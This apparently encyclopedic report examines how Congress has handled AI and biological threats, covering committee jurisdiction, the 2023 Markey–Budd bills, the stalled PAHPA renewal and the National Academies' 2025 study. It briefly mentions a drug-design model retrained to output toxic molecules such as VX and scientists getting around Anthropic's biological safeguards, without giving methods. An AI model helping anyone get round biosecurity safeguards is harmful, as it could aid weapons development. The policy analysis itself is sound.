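# The US Congress and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology on AI and biology

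## How Congress divides responsibility for biological threats and AI

AI-bio convergence is the combined use of artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The term covers both benefits, such as faster drug design, and the potential for misuse. Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have introduced bills on whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary advisory body that Congress created, has recommended ways to combine the two technologies for national advantage.

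By then, congressional committees had spent about twenty years writing law on biodefense, meaning government preparation for, detection of and response to biological attacks and outbreaks. A community of officials, scientists and advocates had grown up around that law. AI has its own legislators and advocates. Determining which community led the work on AI and biology requires reading particular bills, and understanding those bills takes some knowledge of who in Congress may write which laws.

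### Chatbots and biological design tools

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on a model trained mainly on text and can discuss nearly any subject. The biological worry is that it might explain a laboratory method, or work out why an experiment failed, for someone who would otherwise have needed a trained colleague. Specialists call this uplift, meaning the extra ability an AI system gives a person attempting a task, compared with their other resources.

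A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, that predicts or designs the structure or sequence of biological molecules. Its users usually know some biology already, so the concern is more about new biological threats than about helping beginners cause harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has warned that AI could design dangerous DNA sequences that current screening tools would miss, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

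*Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2023) described for Congress how researchers retrained an AI drug-development model, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to generate them instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including the nerve agent VX. These were chemicals rather than pathogens, and they existed only on a computer. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that AI-generated biological sequences must also be synthesized and tested to find out whether they work as predicted. Some experts think that enthusiasts overrate what AI can now do in biology.

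Evidence about chatbots is just as hard to interpret. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that people had got around the biological safeguards on its models. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm.

The two kinds of system overlap, since science-focused chatbots can propose experiments and automated laboratories can run them with little human involvement. The distinction still matters for legislation because a bill that covers only frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could miss a small, specialized design tool.

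### What federal law already covers

Biosecurity aims to prevent the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents, while biosafety concerns accidents. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service stated that the United States has no overarching biosafety or biosecurity law with enforceable penalties, beyond those in the Federal Select Agent Program. That program covers only certain agents and toxins.

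The legal basis for the Federal Select Agent Program is the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The law requires the health department to list the agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and the Agriculture Department to list those that could severely threaten animal or plant health. The two departments run the program jointly and must review their lists at least every two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the lists held 68 agents and toxins in August 2024.

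Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without registering. People with access undergo federal background investigations. Their institutions must write plans for biosafety, biosecurity and incident response, which the program reviews and certifies. The health department's inspector general can investigate violations and impose fines. The program is small, with 8,516 registered individuals and 234 registered institutions in 2022. It regulates physical agents, so using a model to design a sequence on a computer does not trigger its requirements.

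Outside the program, federal control depends mostly on funding. An agency can write a safety policy into the terms of a grant and withhold later funding from a laboratory that ignores it, but privately funded research is generally not covered. The two White House policies of 2026 follow this pattern, and neither requires much of AI developers. A July policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when a laboratory plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that began as a computer design. It does not cover purely computational work, including building biological models, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, takes part. The November policy on synthetic DNA limits where recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy it, and places the duties on suppliers and customers rather than on the developers of design tools.

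Federal criminal law forbids developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, but this ban imposes no routine duties on laboratories or AI companies. Congress also has not passed a law that broadly regulates AI. Legislators who want binding rules where AI and biology overlap therefore have very little existing law to build on, apart from public health law.

### The committees

Standing committees, the permanent panels that each chamber creates in its rules, do most of the work of preparing bills for a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives* and the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* assign subjects to each committee. Biological threats and AI fall under at least six pairs of committees, counting the two intelligence committees, which are formally select committees.

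| Part of the subject | Senate committee | House committee | Agencies a bill might task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health law and biomedical research | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) | Energy and Commerce | Health department |
| Military research and defense policy | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense Department |
| Domestic security and preparedness for attacks | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security | Department of Homeland Security |
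| Intelligence on foreign weapons programs | Select Committee on Intelligence | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Intelligence agencies |
| Technology policy and technical standards | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology | NIST |
| Criminal law | Judiciary | Judiciary | Justice Department |

The jurisdictions of House and Senate committees do not match exactly. House Energy and Commerce covers "public health and quarantine" as well as consumer protection, communications and interstate commerce in general. The Senate splits those subjects. HELP, which lists Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician, as its chairman, covers public health, while Senate Commerce covers consumer products, communications, technology policy and "standards and measurement". Senate bills that address AI-enabled biology as a health problem will therefore usually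 go to a different committee from those that address it as a technology problem, whereas in the House both kinds may go to Energy and Commerce.

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs can consider some bills on biology, even though the list of subjects it inherited in the Senate rules doesn't mention biology. The list includes the organization of the executive branch, which covers proposals for new federal boards, whatever they would review. In July 2024 the committee held a hearing on the Risky Research Review Act, a bill to create a federal board to review life sciences research.

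According to *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate* (Oleszek, 2021), the 1976 resolution that created the Senate intelligence committee lets it claim bills on intelligence matters from standing committees. Standing committees can likewise claim its bills that deal with matters in their own jurisdictions.

Neither chamber has a standing committee for AI. Senators convened a series of AI forums in 2023, and House leaders set up a bipartisan AI task force in 2024. These temporary bodies could gather testimony and publish recommendations, but they could not report a bill, which means formally sending it to the full chamber with a recommendation. That power comes from a chamber's rules or from a resolution. Even a select committee may lack it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, and the forums and the task force had less standing than a select committee.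 Any bill that grew out of them had to go to an existing committee.

A committee can also hold a hearing without having a bill before it. House and Senate rules separate legislative jurisdiction, the authority to receive and report bills, from oversight jurisdiction, the authority to review how laws and programs work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, some committees interpret their oversight role more broadly than others, which leads to disputes. A hearing on AI and biology is therefore evidence of a committee's interest, but the committee may not have the authority to write the resulting law.

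### How a bill reaches a committee

The House and the Senate refer bills to committees in different ways. In the House, the Speaker formally holds the power to refer bills, but the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the daily decisions. Each committee with jurisdiction over a provision should get a chance to consider it, so bills often go to several committees. The Speaker names one the primary committee, usually the one responsible for the bill's main subject. The others also receive the whole bill, but may act only on the parts within their jurisdiction.

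The Senate normally refers a bill to a single committee, the one whose subject "predominates" in the text. According to Oleszek, this usually means the subject that the bill treats at greatest length, except that tax measures go to the Finance Committee however short the tax provision is. Joint referrals are rare and ordinarily require unanimous consent. A short section on biological weapons in a long technology bill will therefore go to the committee that handles the technology bill, and HELP may never formally receive it.

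A bill's drafters have a good deal of influence over which committees receive it, even when the danger it addresses is the same. For example, a hypothetical bill ordering a study of whether AI helps people make pathogens would probably go to HELP and House Energy and Commerce if it amended public health law and assigned the study to the health department. If it assigned the study to NIST and left health law unchanged, it would probably go to Senate Commerce and House Science. If it assigned the study to the Department of Homeland Security, it would suit the two homeland security committees.

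The agency involved matters mainly as a clue to a bill's subject. The Congressional Research Service stressed that the House's jurisdictional statements mostly describe policy areas rather than departments. Some do name an agency; House Armed Services, for example, has jurisdiction over "the Department of Defense generally". The law that a bill amends counts more directly. The House presumes that amendments to an existing law belong to the committee that originated the law. Howard Cannon, a Senate committee chairman, described the same practice in 1977, warning that a committee could expand its jurisdiction by getting its own language into law, because proposals to amend that language would probably be referred back to it.

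This favors committees already responsible for existing statutes, and the age of the rules adds to their advantage. The House codified its list of subjects in 1946, drawing most of it from nineteenth- and twentieth-century precedents. Later revisions left omissions and overlaps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*. When the list doesn't cover a subject, earlier referrals determine which committee handles it, and in the House even a mistaken referral confers jurisdiction if nobody corrects it.

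However, Schneider (2008), who wrote an edition of the same guide, noted that amendments return to the originating committee if they introduce no new subject matter. Two committees could disagree about whether AI is a new subject or only a new route to a danger that public health law already addresses.

### From committee to law

Most bills never leave committee, but those that do can pass on their own. House leaders usually bring up a contested bill under a special rule that sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority passes it. Bills with broad support can pass more quickly under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to forty minutes and bars floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. The Senate passes many uncontroversial bills by unanimous consent, so a single objection can stop one. If senators insist on extended debate, ending it generally takes 60 votes.

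Senators can also bypass committee under Senate Rule XIV, which lets them place a bill directly on the chamber's calendar by objecting at the right moment. Oleszek cautioned that such a bill would probably still need the relevant committee's support to get floor time.

The remaining route is to add the text to a bill that Congress feels obliged to pass. The main example is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law that Congress has enacted every year for more than six decades. The NDAA for fiscal year 2022 created the biotechnology commission. Another possible vehicle is a renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 (PAHPA), the law behind federal health emergency programs, which Congress must periodically reauthorize. A provision can become law this way even if its original bill never received a committee vote. The official record will still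 show the original bill in committee, so a bill's status page alone may not show whether its provisions became law.

Whatever route a bill takes, both chambers must approve the same text within one two-year Congress. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the 120th.

### Four markers

Four facts about each bill help to place it in the biodefense tradition or in the newer politics of AI.

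The committee of referral is the easiest detail to find, since Congress publishes it for every bill, but also the easiest to read too much into. The rules may have determined the referral regardless of the sponsors' intentions. When a provision became law as part of a larger package, the committee that managed the package matters as well as the one that received the original bill.

Sponsors reveal more about a bill's intent. A senator on the HELP Committee who has worked on pandemic law for years and then adds AI to it has a different aim from a member who has mainly written AI bills and then adds biological weapons to a list of dangers. However, many members sit on several committees, and some have a record in both fields.

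A bill's choice of agency shows where its drafters expected to find the expertise. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's emergency preparedness office, works on biodefense, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models. A bill that names NIST as a whole is harder to interpret, because NIST also works on standards for screening synthetic DNA.

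Organized supporters are the companies, research institutes and advocacy groups that publicly endorse a bill. Their endorsements can show whether established biosecurity groups, AI safety organizations or the industry wanted the bill. They are weaker evidence of who wrote it or persuaded a member to introduce it, because a group may endorse a bill after it is written, and much of the persuasion leaves no public record.

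## The 2023 bills to assess AI biosecurity risk

On 18 July 2023, Senators Edward Markey (D-Massachusetts) and Ted Budd (R-North Carolina), both members of the Senate HELP Committee, announced two bills on AI and biological weapons. The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399) would have required ASPR to study whether AI could help people develop such weapons. The Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats (S. 2346) would have required the health secretary to plan for that danger. Neither bill would have imposed requirements on AI companies.

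Both bills would have amended section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, which creates the post of assistant secretary for preparedness and response and lists its duties. PAHPA added the section in 2006. Because the section is part of public health law, the Senate HELP Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee have jurisdiction over it.

### The risk assessment bill

The operative part of the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* is a single new subsection, 2811(h). It would have required ASPR to "conduct risk assessments and implement strategic initiatives or activities" to address whether people could use advances in AI, intentionally or unintentionally, to develop novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons or chemical weapons. Unintentional use would include accidents, such as a researcher designing a more dangerous virus than they meant to.

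The new subsection built on a duty called "threat awareness", which Congress had added to section 2811 in 2019. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the assistant secretary to work with other officials to maintain a current assessment of national security threats. These officials include the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the secretaries of defense and homeland security. The assessment informs preparation for anything that could cause a public health emergency, and the new subsection would have added AI to the subjects it covers.

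The bill named large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and open-source models as examples of AI systems. Anyone can download and run open-source models, so their developers have little control over how people use them. The bill did not name biological design tools. The words "such as" allowed ASPR to include them, and an open-source design tool would have fallen under the second example, but ASPR could have complied by studying only chatbots.

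The bill also did not specify how ASPR should conduct the assessment. It did not require ASPR to measure uplift, so an assessment could have recorded only that a chatbot described a laboratory method accurately.

Reporting was optional under the subsection, which lists two things that ASPR "may" do as part of the work. It could monitor and research global biological catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause sudden, extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to governments, economies or global security. It could also include a summary of its assessment in the National Health Security Strategy. The U.S. Code requires the health secretary to send Congress that strategy every four years, beginning in 2018. The first edition after the bill's introduction was therefore due in 2026, when a summary of chatbots as they stood in 2023 would have been badly out of date.

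Public descriptions of the bill made reporting sound mandatory, but the text does not require it. In *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, the Office of Senator Ted Budd wrote that ASPR would assess the risks "and report to Congress". The law firm Akin told its clients that ASPR would have to issue a report. Congress did have another way to get answers, because section 2811 already requires the assistant secretary to appear before HELP and House Energy and Commerce each fiscal year, unless the committee's chair waives the appearance. Threat awareness is a suggested topic, and sensitive material can be discussed in a closed session.

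The bill also set no deadline for a first assessment and authorized no money. Section 2811 did authorize $250 million a year for related work, mainly on medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs, but only through fiscal year 2023, which ended about ten weeks after the bill was introduced. The bill would not have required AI developers to test their models, share results or give ASPR access, so ASPR would have depended on published research, other agencies and whatever companies chose to provide.

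### The strategy bill

S. 2346, the *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023), was the more demanding of the two bills. It would have required the health secretary to send Congress a strategy for dealing with AI misuse that threatened "national health security" within 180 days of enactment. The secretary would have had to consult AI experts, as well as companies and others developing medical countermeasures.

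The bill would have required the secretary to set out in the strategy the department's own duties and preparedness goals, choose metrics for judging success, identify gaps in public health capabilities and explain how to fill them. The strategy would also have had to address the development of biological weapons and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment, and the secretary could have added other dangers. Budd's office mentioned chemical weapons when describing this bill too, but they appear only in the text of S. 2399.

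The Senate HELP Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees with jurisdiction would have received the strategy in a form that protected national security. The bill used the definition of AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 and did not single out any type of model.

Its amendment to section 2811 concerned a different duty, in paragraph (b)(4)(D), under which the assistant secretary coordinates federal policy before, during and after health emergencies. The bill would have extended this duty to federal responses covered by the new AI strategy, much as Congress had extended it in 2019 to responses under the national plan for cyber incidents. A cyberattack can become a health emergency if it shuts down hospitals, so Congress had made ASPR prepare for one even though it is not a cybersecurity agency. Markey and Budd were similarly treating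 AI as a possible cause of emergencies that ASPR would have to manage.

This bill also provided no funding and imposed no duties on developers, and it did not require the secretary to update the strategy. Although the sponsors presented the two bills as a package, neither bill referred to the other. Only the strategy had a deadline, so the department could have finished its plan for AI threats before ASPR had assessed how serious they were.

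### The House companion

Representatives Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, introduced the House version of the risk assessment bill on 18 July 2023. Its operative wording matches the Senate's.

The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act is H.R. 4704, according to the official House text. In *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), Akin called it H.R. 4702, probably confusing it with the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023), a bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA that Eshoo introduced the same day.

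The House sent H.R. 4704 to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which referred it to its Health Subcommittee on 21 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB4704* (2023). The bill had five cosponsors, three Republicans and two Democrats, according to the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation.

### No further action, and one return

Both bills went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). S. 2346 was officially introduced on 18 July. S. 2399 was introduced on 19 July, a day after its sponsors announced it, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

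All three bills expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, without advancing beyond referral. The bill tracker Congress Docket, in entries from June 2026, lists the referral to HELP as the last action on S. 2399. That was also the last action on S. 2346. The last action on H.R. 4704 was the referral of 21 July.

Budd and Markey reintroduced only the strategy bill, as S. 501, on 10 February 2025. Budd was again the lead sponsor, and the Senate again referred the bill to HELP. Its operative text is the same as in 2023, including the 180-day deadline.

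The sponsors' public case changed slightly between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, Budd's office cited two studies. One, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, explored using AI to design toxic compounds, and the other, by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concerned chatbots helping people without laboratory training to develop pandemic viruses. *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), from Budd's office, cited both again and added a *Wall Street Journal* report, which found that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could "provide instructions for a bioweapon attack". Instructions alone do not show that someone could carry out the attack, but the example let the sponsors point to a product already available to the public.

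S. 501 does not seem to have moved since. An AIP entry from August 2025 shows Markey as the only cosponsor and no action after introduction. In June 2026, LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB501* (2025) still showed the bill as introduced, with no House companion. The bill will expire with the 119th Congress unless Congress enacts it first.

No one appears to have reintroduced the risk assessment bill. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct, and a search there by title finds no version from the 119th Congress. The Congressional Research Service's November 2026 briefing on AI and biosecurity cites several bills from that Congress but no successor. This omission is weak evidence because the briefing also leaves out S. 501, and a sponsor could have reused the idea under another name.

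### Whether ASPR could assess AI models

The sponsors had a reasonable case for studying the problem before regulating it. Budd's office cited two studies in 2023 and concluded from them only that there was "a potential" for AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons. That justified further study, but it would have been weak grounds for restricting AI developers. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, called the bill "a crucial step toward identifying and addressing major new risks" in *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills* (2023).

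*Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2023) listed three endorsers besides the Johns Hopkins center: the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists argued that identifying risks early would protect national security and public health.

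Markey thought Congress could write rules for some biological risks without more study. The same week, he and Eshoo proposed mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Many suppliers already screened voluntarily, so that bill could build on an established practice. No comparable practice existed for AI models in 2023.

ASPR, a health preparedness office, might have struggled to judge whether an AI model was dangerous or to notice when a company's own safety tests were poor. Section 2811 directs the assistant secretary to draw on experience in emergency preparedness, biodefense, medical countermeasures "and other relevant topics", but the list does not include AI. The list is only indirect evidence of what ASPR's staff knew, and its last phrase would have let the office bring in AI specialists, though the bill gave it no money to hire them.

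How strong this objection is depends on what Congress meant by a risk assessment, which the bill did not define. If ASPR had to test models itself, it would need to measure uplift by comparing how people performed on biological tasks with and without the model. It would also want access to versions without the usual safeguards, to see what the model could do if someone got around them. S. 2399 did not secure the AI engineers or the cooperation from developers that this testing would require.

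ASPR could instead have gathered other people's tests and judged what the results meant for public health. The bill's link to the threat awareness duty supports this reading, because that duty consists of coordinating with other agencies. The existing law lets the assistant secretary bring in "other relevant Federal officials", which could have included officials from NIST. But S. 2399 did not require ASPR to consult anyone who understood AI. The strategy bill did, so the objection applies less to it.

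AI specialists working alone could have established that a model gave correct answers about virology, but they would have been less able to judge whether existing drugs would work against a pathogen made with the model's help, or whether hospitals could cope with an outbreak. ASPR oversees the development of countermeasures, helps to coordinate the national stockpile and runs emergency exercises, so it was well placed to judge the consequences of a dangerous model and to prepare for them. The objection is a good reason not to make ASPR the only assessor, particularly without new funds, but it does not justify leaving ASPR out.

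On 20 July 2023, two days after the sponsors' announcement, HELP approved a PAHPA renewal that drew on S. 2399 but gave the AI study to the National Academies instead. The health department would then report on what it had done in response. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey welcomed the change in *HELP Committee Advances Senator Markey's Provisions to Guard Against Health Risks* (2023) but did not explain it, so it is unclear whether the committee doubted ASPR's expertise.

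Some later bills would assign AI evaluation to technical agencies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which AIP lists as introduced in the Senate that September, would have the energy secretary establish an evaluation program for advanced AI. Another Senate bill from the 119th Congress, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools.

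## The pandemic preparedness reauthorization, 2023–2026

The AI study that the Senate HELP Committee approved in July 2023 took up about two pages of a 107-page bill to renew PAHPA. Congress never passed that bill, and by the start of December 2026 it had not passed another renewal. Most of the recorded disagreement was about drug prices, drug shortages and the size of the package.

### What the law authorizes and what lapsed

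Congress passed PAHPA in 2006 to bring together the emergency health laws it had written since the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to ASPR's *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), these included the bioterrorism law of 2002 and the Project BioShield Act of 2004, and Hurricane Katrina had since exposed further weaknesses. Congress renewed PAHPA in 2013 and 2019. The American Hospital Association reported that the House passed the 2019 renewal by voice vote, which usually means that few members object.

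Two grant programs pay for much of the preparation outside Washington. The Public Health Emergency Preparedness program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), supports state and local health departments. ASPR's Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals and ambulance services plan together. For fiscal years 2019 to 2023, Congress authorized annual funding of $685 million for the first and $385 million for the second. PAHPA also covers the Strategic National Stockpile of drugs and supplies, the medical teams the government sends to disasters, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop medical countermeasures.

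Many of these authorizations expired on 30 September 2023, but ASPR did not close. An authorization sets up a program and often states how much money Congress may give it. The money comes from separate appropriations laws, and Congress often funds programs whose authorizations have expired. Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, wrote that Congress had "cobbled together" authorization for many PAHPA programs through continuing resolutions, temporary laws that fund the government when Congress has not agreed on a full budget.

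Provisions without an end date also stayed in force, including the assistant secretary's main duties. ASPR's *A Promise Kept on Saipan* (2026) credits PAHPA with the authority to use the agency's regional emergency coordinators, who worked on Saipan after a typhoon flooded one of the island's two dialysis centers. The coordinators helped the other center take in the flooded center's patients and get a generator when it lost power. This is the agency's account of its own work, but it shows ASPR relying on PAHPA almost three years after the lapse.

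Powers with an end date were more vulnerable because they would lapse unless Congress extended them, in the renewal or in another law. The 2023 Senate bill would have extended several that were about to expire. One lets states temporarily reassign federally funded health workers during an emergency. Another gives companies a limited exemption from antitrust law so they can cooperate on countermeasures. A third rewards the developer of a countermeasure with a voucher for faster federal review of another product.

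The lapse also made planning harder for companies, which may spend years on a drug that only the government will buy. Phyllis Arthur of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an industry group, told a 2026 panel that steady federal funding reduces their risk. Congress also missed a chance to update the law, which it usually does at renewals. The 2019 renewal had added cyber incidents and the threat awareness duty to ASPR's work, and a 2023 renewal could have added AI.

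### Two bills in July 2023

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved H.R. 4421 by 28 votes to 23 on 19 July 2023, according to The Lobby's *Preparing for All Hazards and Pathogens Reauthorization Act* (2023). The next day the Senate HELP Committee approved S. 2333 by 17 to 3, according to the American Hospital Association's *Senate committee advances bill to reauthorize preparedness programs* (2023). Bill Cassidy, then the committee's senior Republican, said that Congress was on track to continue its tradition of renewing the law with bipartisan support, although the narrow House committee vote gave less reason to expect that.

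The two bills differed on drug shortages. Cancer drugs were running short that summer, and the Senate bill would have required manufacturers to warn the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) earlier about supply problems. Endpoints News's *Senate health committee advances pandemic preparedness reauthorization bill* reported that the House bill left shortages out. *US FDA Gets Wanted Pathogen Program, Manufacturers Get Longer BARDA Contracts*, in the trade publication Citeline, described "a myriad of differences" between the bills and expressed doubt that new benefits for the FDA and drug makers would survive the negotiations.

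Drug pricing divided the Senate HELP Committee. Its staff had circulated a discussion draft, the *2023 Reauthorization of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, with a final title for policies "outside the staff agreement". In that title, the staff of chairman Bernie Sanders proposed "reasonable pricing requirements" for BARDA and the CDC, and Cassidy's staff proposed faster federal review as a reward for treatments against national security threats.

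The bill that followed dropped the pricing requirements. It would have commissioned a study of whether cash prizes could replace patents as the reward for inventing drugs, and extended the existing voucher program to 2028. The committee kept the prize study in the bill when it voted, although defenders of drug patents disliked it.

AI was a late addition to the Senate bill. The discussion draft's table of contents lists four sections on biosecurity but none on AI. Section 407, on AI, appears in the text of 18 July 2023, the day Senators Markey and Budd announced their own AI bills.

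The House had less time to consider the idea. H.R. 4421 dates from 30 June, and Eshoo and Crenshaw introduced the House version of the risk assessment bill only the day before the committee voted. H.R. 4421 also had a narrower official purpose than S. 2333. The U.S. House of Representatives (2023) described it as renewing preparedness programs "related to the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response", a phrase that is not in the Senate bill's title.

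### The text of section 407

Section 407 of the Senate HELP Committee's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* would have required the health secretary to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine within 45 days of enactment. The Academies, a private nonprofit that convenes expert panels to advise the government, would have studied "potential vulnerabilities to health security" from the current or future use or misuse of AI.

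That subject was broader than that of the Markey–Budd risk assessment bill, which concerned new pathogens and biological or chemical weapons. Section 407 added radiological and nuclear threats. It covered ordinary use of AI as well as misuse, and it did not define health security, so the panel could have looked at a hospital's reliance on faulty software. It also covered how AI might affect protection from these threats, which would have let the panel count benefits such as faster vaccine design. Like the earlier bill, it named open-source and large language models, but its wording also allowed for biological design tools.

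The study had to assess the dangers that technical advances in AI might create. It also had to cover which agencies were responsible for finding and reducing these dangers, what they were already doing, where the gaps were, and how to improve federal efforts. A panel could have met most of these requirements by interviewing officials and reading plans, without testing an AI model.

This emphasis suited HELP and House Energy and Commerce, the two committees due to receive the report, because they oversee the health department. Giving the work to the Academies also meant that ASPR would not be reviewing its own readiness. The Academies could have recruited virologists, AI engineers and emergency planners to the same panel, but they would still have depended on AI companies to share unpublished test results voluntarily, because section 407 placed no duties on developers.

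The timetable was slow. The Academies would have had two years from the signing of the contract to report to Congress, and the health department another year to describe what it had done to monitor and reduce the risks. Section 407 required no interim findings or later updates. If Congress had passed the bill by the September 2023 deadline and the department had signed a contract 45 days later, the Academies' report would have been due in November 2025 and the department's in November 2026. AI companies release new models several times a year, so a judgment about what chatbots could do would soon have been out of date, though advice on how to divide work among agencies might have stayed useful for longer.

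The committee set stronger requirements for other studies and reviews in the same bill. The prize study came with $3 million and at least two public listening sessions, while section 407 had neither. Section 403 would have had a federal advisory board review the rules for dangerous biological research. The president would then have had to tell Congress where he disagreed with the board and what obstacles its proposals faced. Under section 407, the health department would have had to list its actions, but it could have passed over any recommendation it disliked.

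The bill's firmer response to engineered pathogens was in section 401, which doesn't mention AI. It would have extended the Federal Select Agent Program's list of controlled agents to synthetic agents as virulent or toxic as a listed one, and to genetic material that contributes to a listed agent's ability to cause disease. A laboratory that made such an agent would have had to register, whether the sequence came from a person or a design tool. The health secretary could have exempted agents that did not meet the program's criteria. Section 405 would have updated the government's guidance on screening DNA orders without making screening mandatory.

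### The Academies' 2025 study

The National Academies studied AI and biology anyway. President Biden ordered the defense secretary to commission the work in October 2023, and the Academies published it in March 2025 as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The report concluded that the biological design tools then available could help design simple molecules such as toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. It came out about eight months before the earliest likely deadline for the study in section 407.

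It answered much of the Senate committee's first question, at least for biology. In his order, Biden asked how AI could increase biological risks, how it could reduce them, and what the dangers were of letting developers train models on government-held biological data. The order singled out models trained on biological data, while section 407 singled out large language models. The senators' text would also have covered chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

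The order did not ask the Academies to identify which of the health department's offices were responsible for AI threats or where their abilities fell short, so those questions remained open. And because the study came from an executive order and a Defense Department contract, no law required the health secretary to tell the HELP and Energy and Commerce committees what the department had done in response. A new Congress that revived section 407 could reasonably drop the general scientific assessment and keep the review of federal responsibilities, which would take less time.

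### The December 2024 package

Congress did not enact the House and Senate committees' July 2023 bills. In December 2024 congressional leaders included a PAHPA renewal in a large package built around a continuing resolution. Members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the package's size and scope, according to Murphy, who was writing for the association that represents state and territorial health officials. Congress then removed the renewal and many other provisions. Murphy also blamed the renewal's length for its slow progress.

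The bills expired with the 118th Congress in January 2025. AGORA's *Pandemic Preparedness and Response Act, Sec. 407 ("AI Threats to Health Security")* (2023) lists the AI section as defunct.

There is little sign that anyone fought over Section 407. The Senate staff had openly marked the policies they could not agree on, which concerned drug prices and incentives. The section went into the main bill within weeks of the draft, and 17 of the 20 senators who voted supported that bill. Murphy's account of the removal does not mention AI, and an objection to the size of a whole package is poor evidence of hostility to any one provision. The most likely explanation is that the AI study was dropped because the whole bill was.

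Lobbyists have few reasons to oppose a study that costs little and binds no company, but that does not mean the study has strong support. Senators also have few reasons to hold up a spending deal to defend it. When Budd and Markey returned to the subject in February 2025, they revived their strategy bill but not the study.

### The 2026 attempt

Two House members took up the renewal in 2026: Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee's Health Subcommittee. They began with a request for information, inviting any interested group to suggest what the bill should contain.

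The replies from established health organizations focused on existing programs. In *AHA urges Congress to reauthorize preparedness program*, the American Hospital Association asked for more hospital preparedness money, a stronger medical supply chain and better cybersecurity in health care. The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Responds to RFI on PAHPA Reauthorization* called for a national approach to biosecurity and permanent legal backing for the CDC's monitoring of wastewater for disease.

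A panel at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security early in 2026 had similar priorities. The center's director, Tom Inglesby, who had welcomed the AI risk assessment bill in 2023, spoke about the uncertainty caused by the lapse and about shortages of protective equipment. Murphy's summary of the panel records no discussion of AI. She was writing for state health officials, who care most about grants and stockpiles, so the omission is better evidence of their concerns than of the experts' views.

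John Knox, ASPR's second-ranking official, told the panel that the agency was carrying out an executive order that moves more responsibility for disaster planning to the states. The order also replaces the "all-hazards" approach, which builds general capacity for any emergency, with a "risk-informed" one. Under this approach, officials need a way to decide which threats deserve money. That need could strengthen the case for assessing AI, but it could also lead officials to favor dangers they already know how to measure.

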